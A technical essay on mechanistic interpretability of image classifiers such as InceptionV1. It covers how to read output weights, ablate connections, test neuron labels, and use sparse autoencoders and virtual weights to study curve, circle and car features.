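For the car detector, a search by activations agrees with the circuit that people found by reading weights. Rajaram and colleagues ran this search on 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, choosing five neurons in each layer. It recovered the wheel, window and body neurons as well as neuron 447, and added other neurons that respond to cars.

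Their second experiment gave less support for using weights. They retrained InceptionV1 on 60,000 artificial images, each showing objects from two ImageNet categories, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas, on a plain background. The images covered 20 pairs made from ten categories, so the researchers knew which intermediate concepts the network could use. They used 25 images to find neurons for each concept, cut the connections between the chosen neurons in two layers, and measured how much accuracy fell on pairs that included the concept. Accuracy fell most when the neurons were chosen by their method. It fell less when they chose the most active neurons. Choosing the neurons with the largest weights had almost no effect, much like choosing at random.

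This is a reason not to rely on weight size alone to find a circuit, but it isn't quite a test of the method that found the car detector. Olah and colleagues started from a neuron they had already identified and looked at its largest weights. The paper describes its weight-based comparison only as choosing the neurons with the largest weight magnitudes in each layer. If the comparison didn't start from a neuron for the concept, it would choose the same neurons for tabby cats and pyjamas, and a small effect wouldn't be surprising.

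In the same experiment, the neurons that the retrained network uses for "tabby and pyjamas" overlap heavily with the combined set of its tabby and pyjama neurons. When the researchers cut the sports-car circuit and showed the network a sports car with a loafer, it gave roughly equal probability to every pair that included a loafer. So the network reuses its concepts across categories, at least when the training images encourage it. The two objects can be anywhere on the background, though, so the experiment doesn't test a spatial arrangement like windows above wheels.

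In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) measure links between concepts, which don't have to correspond to neurons. They divide 50 images of a category into regions and group the regions by their activations in each layer, treating each group as a concept. To measure how strongly an earlier concept is linked to a later one, they take regions that show the later concept and use gradients to check whether a small push towards the earlier concept would bring the activations closer to the later one. The strength of the link is the share of regions for which it would. A strength of 0.9 means that the earlier concept helps in 90 per cent of the regions, however little it helps in each. The score measures how consistent the effect is, unlike an output weight, which measures the effect's size.

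In the VGG16 network, the method found a concept for a wheel on the road that combines wheels with patches of asphalt. In InceptionV1, late concepts for jays draw on bird parts, tree branches and background, while late background concepts draw only on earlier background. Across ten categories and three networks, the number of concepts peaked at around 20, about 30 to 40 per cent of the way through the network. Each concept had 5 to 15 links on average. By the last layer, about two concepts remained, typically the object and its surroundings. These figures are for one category at a time, so they aren't counts of all the features in a network.

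Kwon and colleagues come closer to asking what a given neuron is for. In ResNet50, they found a wheel concept common to tanks, minibuses and moving vans, and a pattern of radiating lines common to daisies and peacocks. They also removed the neurons in the circuits they found for 100 ImageNet images. Averaged over four convolutional networks, this lowered the score for the network's answer, before conversion to a probability, by 8.60. Removing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 2.35, and removing neurons outside the circuits lowered it by 1.74.

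Their method has a second filter, which keeps a link only if the two neurons share enough of the images that excite them most. This removes connections between apparently unrelated neurons, but it also favours circuits in which each step refines the last. In a picture of a peacock, for example, one circuit runs from blue tones to blue scales and textured surfaces, and then to blue patterns on decorative objects. The filter could easily reject a neuron that contributes one small part to a very different feature, as a high-low frequency detector does for an object's outline. In a survey of 33 people, more than 90 per cent found the connections appropriate, but the filter had already removed many that would have looked odd.

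Automated searches also do little to detect inhibition. Kwon and colleagues set all negative effects to zero. Rajaram and colleagues choose the neurons with the highest total scores, so an inhibitory connection makes a neuron less likely to appear. In the diagrams by Kowal and colleagues, stronger positive contributions have darker lines, so the line from a concept that consistently inhibits another would look faint. None of these methods is well suited to finding the inhibition between left-facing and right-facing dog heads, or the negative weights through which a break in an object inhibits neuron 314.

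The results of these methods can change with the choice of example images. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this by running a search many times, each time deleting a random part of the image set. They keep a neuron if it appears in nearly all the runs, reject it if it appears in hardly any, and leave it undecided otherwise. In their vision experiments, on two ResNets and a vision transformer, they score neurons by activation, relevance to the output or rank, and don't read weights.

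The procedure comes with a guarantee, which holds with high statistical confidence. If each run deletes an image with probability $p$, and a decision requires agreement in more than a share $\tau$ of runs, the firm decisions stay the same after any $r$ additions, removals or replacements of images, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With $p=0.9$ and $\tau=0.9$, for example, $r$ is 4. On images unlike those used for the search, the resulting circuits were up to 56 per cent more accurate than those from a single run and had up to 41 per cent fewer neurons. For African crocodiles, the procedure kept neurons for teeth and left out one for birds.

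A stable circuit can still include an irrelevant feature. If every crocodile photograph shows water, a water neuron will stay in the circuit after any number of deletions. Output weights don't depend on the choice of images, although the labels used to interpret them do.

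## When do output weights mislead, and how can a reading be tested?

A connection's weight is the same in every picture, but its effect varies. Suppose a curve detector feeds two downstream neurons, one for clock faces with a weight of 0.9 and one for the rims of cups with a weight of 0.3, each at a single offset. Ranking them by weight would put the clock neuron first, but the rim connection could easily matter more over a large set of photographs.

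### Weight, contribution and effect

The weight gives a connection's possible influence, which is how much the downstream neuron's total input would change per unit of activation. Multiplying the weight by the activation in a particular picture gives the contribution, which is how much the connection changes that total in that picture. Cutting the connection and measuring the change in the output gives the effect. The curve detector has an activation of 2 in each row below.

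| Picture and client | Weight | Contribution | Total from everything else | Output | Output after the cut | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup, rim client | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| cup, clock client | 0.9 | 1.8 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| clock, clock client | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 2.8 | 1 | 1.8 |

The cup's curve raises the clock client's total from −4 to −2.2, but ReLU gives zero for both. Suppose the curve detector fires in 100 of 1,000 pictures, only one of those 100 shows a clock, and the rim client has the values in the first row in all 100. Averaged over the 1,000 pictures, the effect of the clock connection is 0.0018, and the effect of the rim connection is 0.06, about 33 times as large.

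A large weight also matters little if the two neurons rarely fire together. If nearly all the clocks in the photographs were square, the clock client would fire mostly when the curve detector was inactive and contributed nothing.

Inhibition is easy to miss with a gradient. If the weight in the last row were −0.9, the client's total would be 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so its output would be zero. Cutting the connection would raise the output to 1. But because the client is below its threshold, the gradient is zero, and so is activation times gradient. This measure therefore misses an inhibitory connection in exactly the pictures where the inhibition silences the client.

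An effect on the client may also barely reach the next layer. Suppose that the clock client outputs 2.8 at one position and 2.7 at the next, where the curve detector contributes nothing. Max pooling passes on 2.8. After the cut, the output at the first position falls to 1, so max pooling passes on 2.7. The client's output drops by 1.8 at that position, but the value passed to the next layer drops by only 0.1.

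The result of a cut depends on what replaces the missing signal. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists zero, the mean, and the activation from a run on another input (interchange ablation). For curve detector 379, which is silent in 89 per cent of cases, zero is a normal value. For a neuron that rarely drops below 3, the mean is a fairer replacement, because zero would put the later layers in a state that never occurred in training, and the resulting damage could make the neuron look more important than it is.

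### Two routes that cancel

Expanded weights can hide a strong influence. Neuron 89 of conv2d2 is among the strongest inputs to the high-low frequency detectors, which in turn excite neuron 345 of mixed3b, which detects vertical boundaries. But according to *Visualizing Weights*, this influence is lost in the expanded weights between neurons 89 and 345.

A small network with two routes reproduces the problem. Let $f_L$ and $f_R$ be the activations of a fine-texture neuron to the left and right of a vertical line. One detector fires when the left side is finer and another when the right side is finer, and a boundary client adds them together:

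$$A=\text{ReLU}(f_L-f_R),\qquad B=\text{ReLU}(f_R-f_L),\qquad \text{input to client}=0.5A+0.5B$$

The expanded weight from the left side is 0.5 × 1 through $A$ plus 0.5 × (−1) through $B$, which is zero. The same goes for the right side. With ReLU in place, the client behaves quite differently:

| $f_L$ | $f_R$ | $A$ | $B$ | Input to client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
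| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fine texture on the left adds 2 if the right side is smooth and subtracts 2 if the right side already has fine texture. Both effects are real, but they never occur in the same picture.

Expanded weights can also be too large. If the client had a weight of −0.5 from $B$, the expanded weight from the left side would be 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. But $A$ and $B$ can't both be active, so a small change in $f_L$ never moves the client by more than half of what this weight predicts.

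*Visualizing Weights* suggests several remedies but leaves the details to a future article. One is to find the largest gradient that can occur between the two neurons. In the example, this is 0.5 from the left side, when $A$ is active and $B$ isn't. This gradient reveals the excitation that the expanded weight hides, and the smallest gradient would reveal the inhibition. But with hundreds of neurons in the middle layer, the largest gradient might require a combination of active neurons that no photograph produces.

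Another remedy is to compute the gradient on a single picture. With fine texture on the left only, the gradient is 0.5 from the left side and −0.5 from the right. With fine texture on the right only, the signs swap. On a blank wall both detectors are off and both gradients are zero, so someone who tested only that picture could wrongly conclude that there is no connection.

The remaining suggestion is to collect gradients from many pictures and factor them into a few patterns. In this example, each picture with a boundary gives one of two gradient rows, (0.5, −0.5) or (−0.5, 0.5). The rows average to zero if both are equally common, but a factorisation that keeps positive and negative parts in separate columns recovers the two routes. It also shows how many pictures use each route, which we can't learn from the weights or the best case.

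An easier option needs no pictures. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* keeps positive and negative influences separate when tracing connections across several layers. In the two-route example, this would give 0.5 and −0.5 instead of a single zero. The researchers concede that a network without its non-linear steps is not a great approximation of the real one, but defend it as a rough guide to what would have happened in the later layer if the neurons in between had fired.

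### Excitation and inhibition across a network

The same kind of cancellation can affect a neuron's influence on the network's final answer. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) measures this influence in ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network than InceptionV1. It builds on Lehky and Sejnowski's distinction between receptive and projective fields and defines a neuron's contribution as the combination of the two, so a neuron that fires strongly contributes nothing if its activity doesn't affect the answer.

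Multiplying activation by gradient is the simplest way to estimate a contribution, but it can be badly wrong near a threshold. Suppose a neuron fires at 3 and the output is $\text{ReLU}(h-1)$, where $h$ is the neuron's activation. The gradient at 3 is 1, so the estimate is 3, but the output is only 2. Melander and colleagues mainly used integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a neutral starting point to the actual input. As $h$ rises from 0 to 3, the gradient is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest, so the contribution is 3 × ⅔ = 2. Integrated gradients always add up to the change in the output, apart from small errors from computing the average over a limited number of steps (ten in this study).

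The researchers calculated how much ResNet-50's neurons contributed to the network's top-scoring category for each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They added up positive and negative contributions separately across the positions in each photograph. In the early layers, the two totals were highly correlated, so a neuron that strongly supported the category at some positions also strongly opposed it at others. The correlation weakened through the network, and later neurons tended to either mostly support the category or mostly oppose it.

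An early curve detector's net contribution can hide most of what the neuron does. With invented numbers, it might add 3 to the score for "car" where it responds to the wheels and subtract 2.5 where it responds to the curve of a hill. The net contribution of 0.5 would make it look almost irrelevant. Melander and colleagues raise the possibility that early features such as edges and textures are strongly correlated across an image, and that neurons may need to make both positive and negative contributions to remove the correlation.

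A neuron's contribution to a class score can have the opposite sign from its output weight. For example, if a curve detector excites a downstream neuron that lowers the "car" score, the detector's output weight is positive but its contribution to "car" is negative. Contributions to the final score also don't identify which downstream neurons use the feature, so they complement a reading of output weights but can't replace it.

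The study then tested its measurements by ablation. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions to find groups of neurons that tend to drive the answer together. For each category, they chose the group most closely associated with it and removed that group's leading neurons. For black widow spiders, they used the top two groups, and removing 2 per cent of the neurons greatly reduced accuracy on that category while leaving the others largely unaffected. When they kept only the selected neurons, the network could classify black widows but little else.

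Groups found the same way from activations worked less well, and the researchers had to remove more neurons before the network could no longer recognize the category. This is good evidence that contributions identify neurons the network relies on. But the researchers built the contribution-based groups from positive contributions only, so the ablations don't test their findings about inhibition.

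### The long tail of small weights

A ranked list of clients leaves out hundreds of small connections, which together can outweigh a large one. Suppose a curve detector has a weight of 0.5 to one client and 0.02 to each of 400 others. All these clients are above their thresholds, and each has a weight of 0.2 to the same later neuron. Each unit of the curve detector's activation then adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the later neuron's input through the strong connection and 400 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 1.6 through the weak ones.

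If the signs of the small weights were random instead, the weak routes would mostly cancel. Their combined effect would typically be about

$$0.02\times0.2\times\sqrt{400}=0.08$$

which is slightly less than the strong route. The size of the weights is the same in both cases, so a histogram of weight sizes can't settle how much the tail matters. Nor can the share of the total squared weight, which ignores signs. It depends on whether the small weights work together.

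Pruning experiments give a partial answer. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* describes a search for the smallest circuit behind each of AlexNet's 1,000 category outputs. The algorithm scores every connection by its contribution to the category output, removes the lowest-scoring ones, and checks how well the remaining connections reproduce the original function. A median of 5.0 per cent of the connections reached 85 per cent of the unpruned network's score.

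This suggests that most connections matter little for any single category, but it doesn't justify reading only the largest 5 per cent of weights, because the algorithm chose connections by their contribution rather than by the size of their weights. A connection that is useless for one category may also be essential for another, so the 1,000 small circuits combined could include far more than 5 per cent of the network. Reaching 85 per cent of a score also leaves part of that score unexplained.

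*Visualizing Weights* suggests that the tail of small weights matters, because some neurons respond to several unrelated things and these weights may carry part of that information. To test a reading, one can cut every connection it leaves out, replace the missing signals with their averages, and check whether the later neurons still behave as before.

### Reading a sample of the routes

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, November 2026) shows how a partial reading can go wrong. Ahmed gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of a small image classifier as plain text and asked what the network had learned to classify. Each network had about 125,000 weights. Claude had no calculator, couldn't run the network, and didn't know the names of the categories.

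Several of these networks had 78 hidden units between the last convolutional layer and the outputs. To find out which category a convolutional neuron supports, one has to follow its connections through all 78 units and add up the routes, as with expanded weights. By its own account, the language model used only some of them. Ahmed checked several of its claims against the full set:

| Network | Hidden units used | Claim | Result with all 78 |
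|---|---|---|---|
| satellite images, six types of land | 10 to 18 | four claims about which output a neuron favours most | three correct |
| cats and dogs | 10 | evidence for the category is strongest in the top row of the grid and falls steadily towards the bottom | wrong: it peaks in the second row |

For the cats and dogs, the ten sampled units gave values of about 0.33, 0.28, 0.23 and 0.16 from top to bottom, which the language model took as a sign of heads and ears. The averages over all 78 units were 0.109, 0.144, 0.107 and 0.092. The sampled values are roughly two to three times as large, perhaps because the language model picked units with unusually strong weights. Those units can show a clear pattern that doesn't hold for the other 68.

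The satellite network produced a different kind of error, which shows that a reader can identify a connection correctly and still misunderstand what it is for. The language model correctly found that a neuron for dark green favours output 4 most, but it called that output "frog", although the output stood for trees and the neuron fires most on trees. It also described another neuron as "blue", but that neuron's activity falls as images get bluer and is highest for grassland and roads.

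Ahmed ran most configurations only once, and the numbers of sampled units come from the language model's own reports. Another Claude system assigned the scores under rules that Ahmed had mostly fixed in advance, and no second person checked them. The study shows little about how well a person with ordinary software would do, since a computer can add up all 78 routes instantly. The naming errors are more relevant to people, who also have to decide what each neuron represents.

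### How far can one trust a client's label?

A client's label usually starts from its optimised image, but *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that such images can be completely misleading. The researchers added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from optimised images and switches between two signals. A neuron in the last layer could then respond to feathers in photographs while its optimised image showed a doughnut. Scrambling the optimised images for the whole layer in this way reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

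This proves only that the method can fail, because nobody has tampered with the ordinary InceptionV1. Geirhos and colleagues therefore ran a second test on the unaltered network. They made an optimised image for each category in the last layer and compared the activity it produced in earlier layers with the activity produced by photographs of the same category. Through the first two-thirds of the network, the two patterns of activity were about as dissimilar as those produced by photographs of unrelated categories. They became more similar only in the last third.

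This is weaker evidence against the labels in mixed3b and mixed4a, because the test used images optimised for whole categories such as cats. The optimisation has great freedom in how it activates the cat output in the last layer. It has less freedom with a circle detector, because the image passes through far fewer layers. The same comparison would be easy to run for a supposed circle detector in mixed4a, using the activity in mixed3b. If its optimised image activated the curve detectors but the photographs that excite it did not, the label would agree with the weights but be wrong about how the neuron works in practice.

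The circuits researchers have a partial defence, since whatever appears in an optimised image did make the neuron fire more. But the same pattern may not explain the neuron's activity in photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that knowing what excites a neuron most and least doesn't reveal how it responds to anything else, unless one already knows a great deal about the neuron. For example, two neurons might both fire at 10 for a perfect ring, while one also fires at 4 for fur and the other at 4 for stripes. Both can have the same optimised image, even though photographs with fur or stripes may be hundreds of times more common than those with perfect rings. The proof shows that optimised images can't guarantee a correct reading, but not that they are usually wrong. The researchers consider them useful for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis about it.

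Experiments with people suggest that labels describe weaker responses poorly. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested 767 neurons from nine networks, including InceptionV1, in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). Participants saw images that excite a neuron strongly and images that excite it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. When the new photographs were the most extreme ones available, people who had seen example photographs were right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Optimised images helped less than photographs in every network where the researchers compared the two.

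The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by using less extreme photographs, at the 99th percentile of the neuron's activity. Performance dropped sharply, and people who had seen only optimised images did little better than chance. This matters for output weights because most of what a downstream neuron receives comes from ordinary activations, not the few strongest. However, neither network was InceptionV1, and the participants had only example images for each neuron, while the circuits researchers spent months studying the curve detectors.

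An earlier experiment tested causal understanding more directly. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021), people predicted how covering part of a photograph would affect a neuron's activation. They were right 68 per cent of the time with optimised images to help them, and 60 per cent of the time without any images. Simpler aids worked about as well as optimised images.

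These results weaken the argument from use, because it depends on independent labels for the clients. If a supposed circle detector turns out to respond mainly to fur, its weights from the curve detectors stay the same but no longer support the claim that those detectors help find circles. Geirhos and colleagues recommend always combining optimised images with other methods, including photographs.

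### Predicting the effect of an edit

The most direct way to test a reading is to write down a prediction of what a change to the weights will do, then make the change. But removing a curve detector takes its signal away from every neuron that receives it, so a weaker response in later layers doesn't show which connection was responsible. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Žukowska et al., 2026) similarly criticizes earlier searches for circuits in vision networks for identifying important neurons but not the connections between them.

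*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines an ablation that isolates one connection by replacing a single input to a single component with a chosen value and leaving the same signal intact everywhere else. In InceptionV1, this takes an extra step when the client is behind a bottleneck, because many clients share each bottleneck channel. One can compute the branch twice, once normally and once with the curve detector set to zero, and use the second result only for the chosen client.

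In a plain convolutional layer, cutting a connection changes the downstream neuron's summed input by exactly that connection's contribution. This change can be calculated from the weights and activations, so measuring it can't refute a reading. Testing a reading requires a prediction about which pictures will show an effect, or about what will happen in later layers.

The toy circle detector with eight curve inputs shows what such predictions look like. It has a weight of +1 for each arc in its proper place, −0.5 for each arc on the opposite side, and a bias of −5. Its outputs after three different edits would be:

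| Edit | Full circle | Circle with a gap at the top | Evolute | Texture with every arc everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| cut the connection from the "top" arc detector | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| remove all the negative weights | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| turn every grid by 180 degrees | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The first edit should weaken the response to a full circle but not to a circle whose top is already missing. If a real circle detector responded less to both, the reading of that connection would be wrong or incomplete. The second edit tests whether the inhibition serves to reject textures. The last edit should turn a circle detector into an evolute detector, a result that few rival accounts would lead us to expect.

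Real neurons have many other inputs, so the direction and pattern of the changes matter more than the exact values. As a comparison, the experimenter should also cut connections from neurons that are unrelated to curves but make a similar contribution on average. If that cut weakens the response to circles just as much, the damage isn't specific to curves.

A cut with no effect is harder to interpret because another input may supply the same evidence. The circle detectors in mixed3b, for instance, could get some of it from the small circle detector in mixed3a. Cutting the curve connections one at a time and then all together helps test for this. If no single cut has an effect but the combined cut silences the neuron, the inputs are interchangeable. If the neuron still detects circles without any of them, it doesn't depend on those curve detectors, even if the weight grids look tidy.

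Automated searches can mislead for the same reason. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, a common procedure works backwards from the output and removes each connection whose ablation barely changes the result. If two connections carry the same evidence, the procedure can drop whichever one it tests first and then has to keep the other. The final circuit would make one look essential and the other useless.

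The way of measuring the change can hide things too. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses the average proportional fall in later activations after an ablation:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{d}\frac{\Delta d}{d}$$

Here $d$ is the original activation of a later neuron, $\Delta d$ is how much it falls, and $N$ is the number of later neurons. If one later neuron falls from 4 to 3 and another from 1 to 0.5, the average is (0.25 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.38. If a third, which the removed neuron had inhibited, rises from 1 to 1.5, it contributes −0.5 and the average drops to about 0.08. Reporting rises and falls separately keeps them from cancelling.

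No published experiment appears to have cut the connections from InceptionV1's curve detectors to its circle detectors and measured what changed. The hand-built network in *Curve Circuits* doesn't include those connections. In the closest study, Hamblin and colleagues used pruning to extract smaller circuits that preserve a concentric-circle detector's responses to only a selection of images, but they didn't isolate the connections from curve detectors. The account of how curves become circles therefore rests on the positions and signs of the weights.

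Anyone running the missing experiment in PyTorch should first check that their copy of InceptionV1 matches the original. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that a normalisation layer in the Lucent library's version differed slightly from the original, which significantly changed the network's behaviour. The paper links to a correction. Comparing the copy's activations with the original's on a few photographs would reveal the problem before it affected an ablation.

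## What happens when one neuron carries several features?

Neuron 55 of InceptionV1's mixed4e layer responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Olah and colleagues found no sign that these share some subtle property. The neuron's optimised images contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic.

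A polysemantic neuron's output weights are hard to interpret because each weight multiplies the neuron's whole activation. Suppose neuron 55 responds to cat faces and car fronts, and has a weight of 0.5 to a later neuron that responds to both cats and lorries. The connection might carry evidence from cat faces to "cat", from car fronts to "lorry", or both. It also makes a car front count as evidence for a cat, whether or not that helps the network. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them covers 25 possible connections between features, and a chain of three such neurons has 125 possible routes.

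Cutting the connection removes all of these uses at once. An experimenter could measure the effect on cat photographs and car photographs separately, but only after finding out everything that both neurons respond to.

### A car feature in dog neurons

The car detector in mixed4c seems to respond only to cars, but the network spreads the car feature over neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. Someone who judged the car detector only by the neurons it feeds into might conclude that it helps to recognise dogs. Studying what excites the car detector would not reveal this problem, because its own responses are ordinary.

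Mixed4c has a separate car neuron, and the network mixes cars with dogs only afterwards. Polysemantic neurons can therefore form even when the network is able to detect the features separately. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, meaning that the network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading features over shared neurons. They don't report what share of the car signal goes to dog neurons.

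For example, two neurons can hold three features, each either present or absent. A beagle activates neuron 1, a poodle activates neuron 2, and a car activates both. In the next layer, the beagle client computes neuron 1 minus neuron 2, the poodle client computes neuron 2 minus neuron 1, and the car client adds the two and subtracts 1.2. ReLU then sets negative results to zero.

| At this position | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Beagle client | Poodle client | Car client |
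|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| beagle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| poodle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| car and beagle | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.8 |
| beagle and poodle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The next layer recovers each of the three features when it appears alone. When a car and a beagle appear together, the car client fires more than twice as strongly as it should. The next layer cannot distinguish a beagle and a poodle together from a car.

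Whether sharing a neuron is worthwhile depends on how often the features appear in the same picture. If cars appear in 1 per cent of pictures and dogs in 10 per cent, independently of each other, both appear in only 0.1 per cent. The network then has a usable car feature in nine out of ten car pictures without dedicating a neuron to it. The overlap is even rarer in photographs that centre on one labelled object.

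Larger layers have room for many more features. If each feature is a direction in the space of activations, a layer can have only as many exactly perpendicular directions as it has neurons, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A later neuron can read one of these directions with little interference from the others, provided few features are active at a time.

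### How a sparse autoencoder finds the features

In 2020, Olah and colleagues hoped that someone would find a way to "unfold" a network so that each polysemantic neuron became several pure features. Sparse autoencoders do something like this to a layer's activations, without changing the network itself. Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applies them to the first five layers in four steps:

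1. Collect activations. At one position in one image, the activations of the layer's neurons form a list of numbers, $a$. Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet image, favouring positions with strong activations because most of an image is quiet background. Training continued until the model had processed 5 billion lists.
2. Encode each list. Every dictionary feature $j$ has an encoder vector $e_j$, with one number per neuron. Its activation is $f_j = \text{ReLU}(e_j\cdot a + c_j)$, where $c_j$ is a constant.
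3. Decode. Every feature also has a decoder vector $g_j$, which gives the pattern of neuron activations that the feature stands for. Adding up the active features gives an approximation of the original list: $\hat a = b + \sum_j f_j\,g_j$.
4. Adjust all the vectors and constants to make the following sum small:

$$\|a-\hat a\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j f_j\,\|g_j\|$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises every active feature. If a pattern of activity occurs whenever there is a car, giving that pattern its own entry adds less to the penalty than building it from several others each time. The penalty includes the length of the decoder vector, $\|g_j\|$, because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making $f_j$ tiny and $g_j$ huge.

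In the beagle, poodle and car example, the dictionary would have three entries with decoder vectors pointing along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The weights of the three clients would be the encoder vectors.

Whoever trains the autoencoder chooses the dictionary's size and the strength $\lambda$ of the penalty. Gorton used eight dictionary features per neuron in mixed3b. Bozoukov used 16 per neuron in later layers and replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps the 32 largest activations and sets the others to zero. Different choices can produce different features, so a dictionary feature, like a neuron's label, is a hypothesis.

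### From neuron weights to virtual weights

The network stores weights between neurons, not between dictionary features, but a reader can calculate one from the other. When feature $j$ in the earlier layer is active, it adds $f_j\,g_j[i]$ to the activation of each neuron $i$. Through the layer's weights, this adds $f_j\sum_i w[d,i,o]\,g_j[i]$ to the total of each later neuron $o$. A later feature $k$ then multiplies neuron $o$'s activation by $e_k[o]$. If we ignore the later neurons' ReLU, the effect per unit of $f_j$ is

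$$V[d,j,k] = \sum_o\sum_i e_k[o]\;w[d,i,o]\;g_j[i]$$

This is the virtual weight between the two features. It equals the later feature's encoder vector times the layer's weights times the earlier feature's decoder vector. The 2020 essay's glossary already gives a similar formula for any two combinations of neurons. As before, $d$ is the offset, so each pair of features has a grid of weights that a reader can rank, rotate and compare. If the client is a single neuron with a clear meaning, such as a circle detector, its encoder vector is 1 for that neuron and 0 for every other.

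In an example with invented numbers and a single offset, neurons A and B feed neurons P and Q. The "car" feature adds 2 to A and 1 to B, while the "dog" feature adds 1 to A and 2 to B. P's weights are 2 from A and 1 from B, and Q's are 1 from A and 2 from B. All four weights are positive, so a direct reading suggests only that A and B each excite both P and Q. In the later layer, the "vehicle" feature has the encoder vector (5, −4) and the "animal" feature has (−4, 5).

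| Active feature | A | B | P | Q | Vehicle: 5P − 4Q | Animal: −4P + 5Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 9 |

The last two columns are the virtual weights. The car feature excites "vehicle" and has no effect on "animal", and the dog feature does the reverse, even though every neuron in the example responds to both cars and dogs.

The result depends on ignoring ReLU. If P and Q each have a bias of −5, a car alone brings P to 0 and Q to −1, so both output zero and "vehicle" receives nothing, despite a virtual weight of 9. When a car and a dog appear together, both neurons output 9 − 5 = 4, and "vehicle" receives 5 × 4 − 4 × 4 = 4. The car's effect on "vehicle" therefore depends on whether a dog is also present.

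The formula leaves out the extra ReLU in InceptionV1's bottlenecks. The dictionary also never reconstructs the activations perfectly, and the network can use the leftover activity even though it has no virtual weights. The size of a virtual weight is partly arbitrary, like the size of a weight between neurons, because doubling a decoder vector while halving the feature's activation leaves the reconstruction the same.

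### The missing curve detectors

The ten curve detectors of mixed3b leave some gaps between their preferred orientations. Gorton trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer's 5×5 branch and measured how its dictionary features responded to drawings of curves at many orientations and radii. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons, while others responded to orientations in the gaps that no single neuron responds to.

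Part of the missing information was in the "double curve" neurons. The autoencoder split one of these, neuron 359, mainly into three features: one for each of its two orientations and one that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell, while that of the two single-curve features rose. This supports the suspicion, although a stronger penalty could also split a feature that the network uses as a unit.

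Neuron 376, one of the object boundary detectors that receive input from high-low frequency detectors, also carries two features. One responds to boundaries in general, and the other to boundaries in the same orientation with fur on one side. An output weight from neuron 376 could therefore connect it to a downstream neuron that detects object outlines or to one that detects animals.

Later autoencoders trained on the whole of mixed3b showed that features can spread across branches, whereas Gorton had first assumed that each would stay within the branch whose window size suited it best. The feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80 per cent of its positive weight there, and some features had almost none. Curve features were among the most concentrated, which fits the earlier finding that curve neurons cluster in that branch. A dictionary trained on one branch misses the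 part of a feature that lies in the others, so virtual weights calculated from it would be incomplete.

The study didn't trace how later layers use the new curve features. Neither did Gorton's later work on symmetry, which compared features within mixed3b. So this kind of evidence, which helped establish what the ten curve neurons detect, is still missing for the curve features that fall between them.

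It would be easy to combine the weights from mixed3b to a circle detector in mixed4a according to each new feature's decoder vector, and check whether the positive weights lie at the expected angle. But the result might be less informative than it looks. If a new feature's decoder vector is half of one curve neuron and half of its neighbour, its grid will be the average of their two grids, so its positive weights would lie between theirs even if the network had no use for the intermediate orientation. The test would be more informative for features that depend heavily on double-curve neurons, whose grids a reader can't predict in this way.

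### Many curve features or one?

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) argues that both the curve neurons and Gorton's features are fragments of a single, continuous representation. An ordinary sparse autoencoder needs a separate feature for each range of orientations. The paper's version groups directions into blocks, so one dictionary entry can have several coordinates. A single block can then represent curves of different orientations: its overall activity shows whether a curve is present, and its coordinates give the curve's orientation.

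A single block trained on InceptionV1 stayed active for curves at every orientation. As a synthetic curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's activity traced a closed loop. Fel and colleagues split the loop into waves that repeat once, twice or three times per turn, which accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance respectively.

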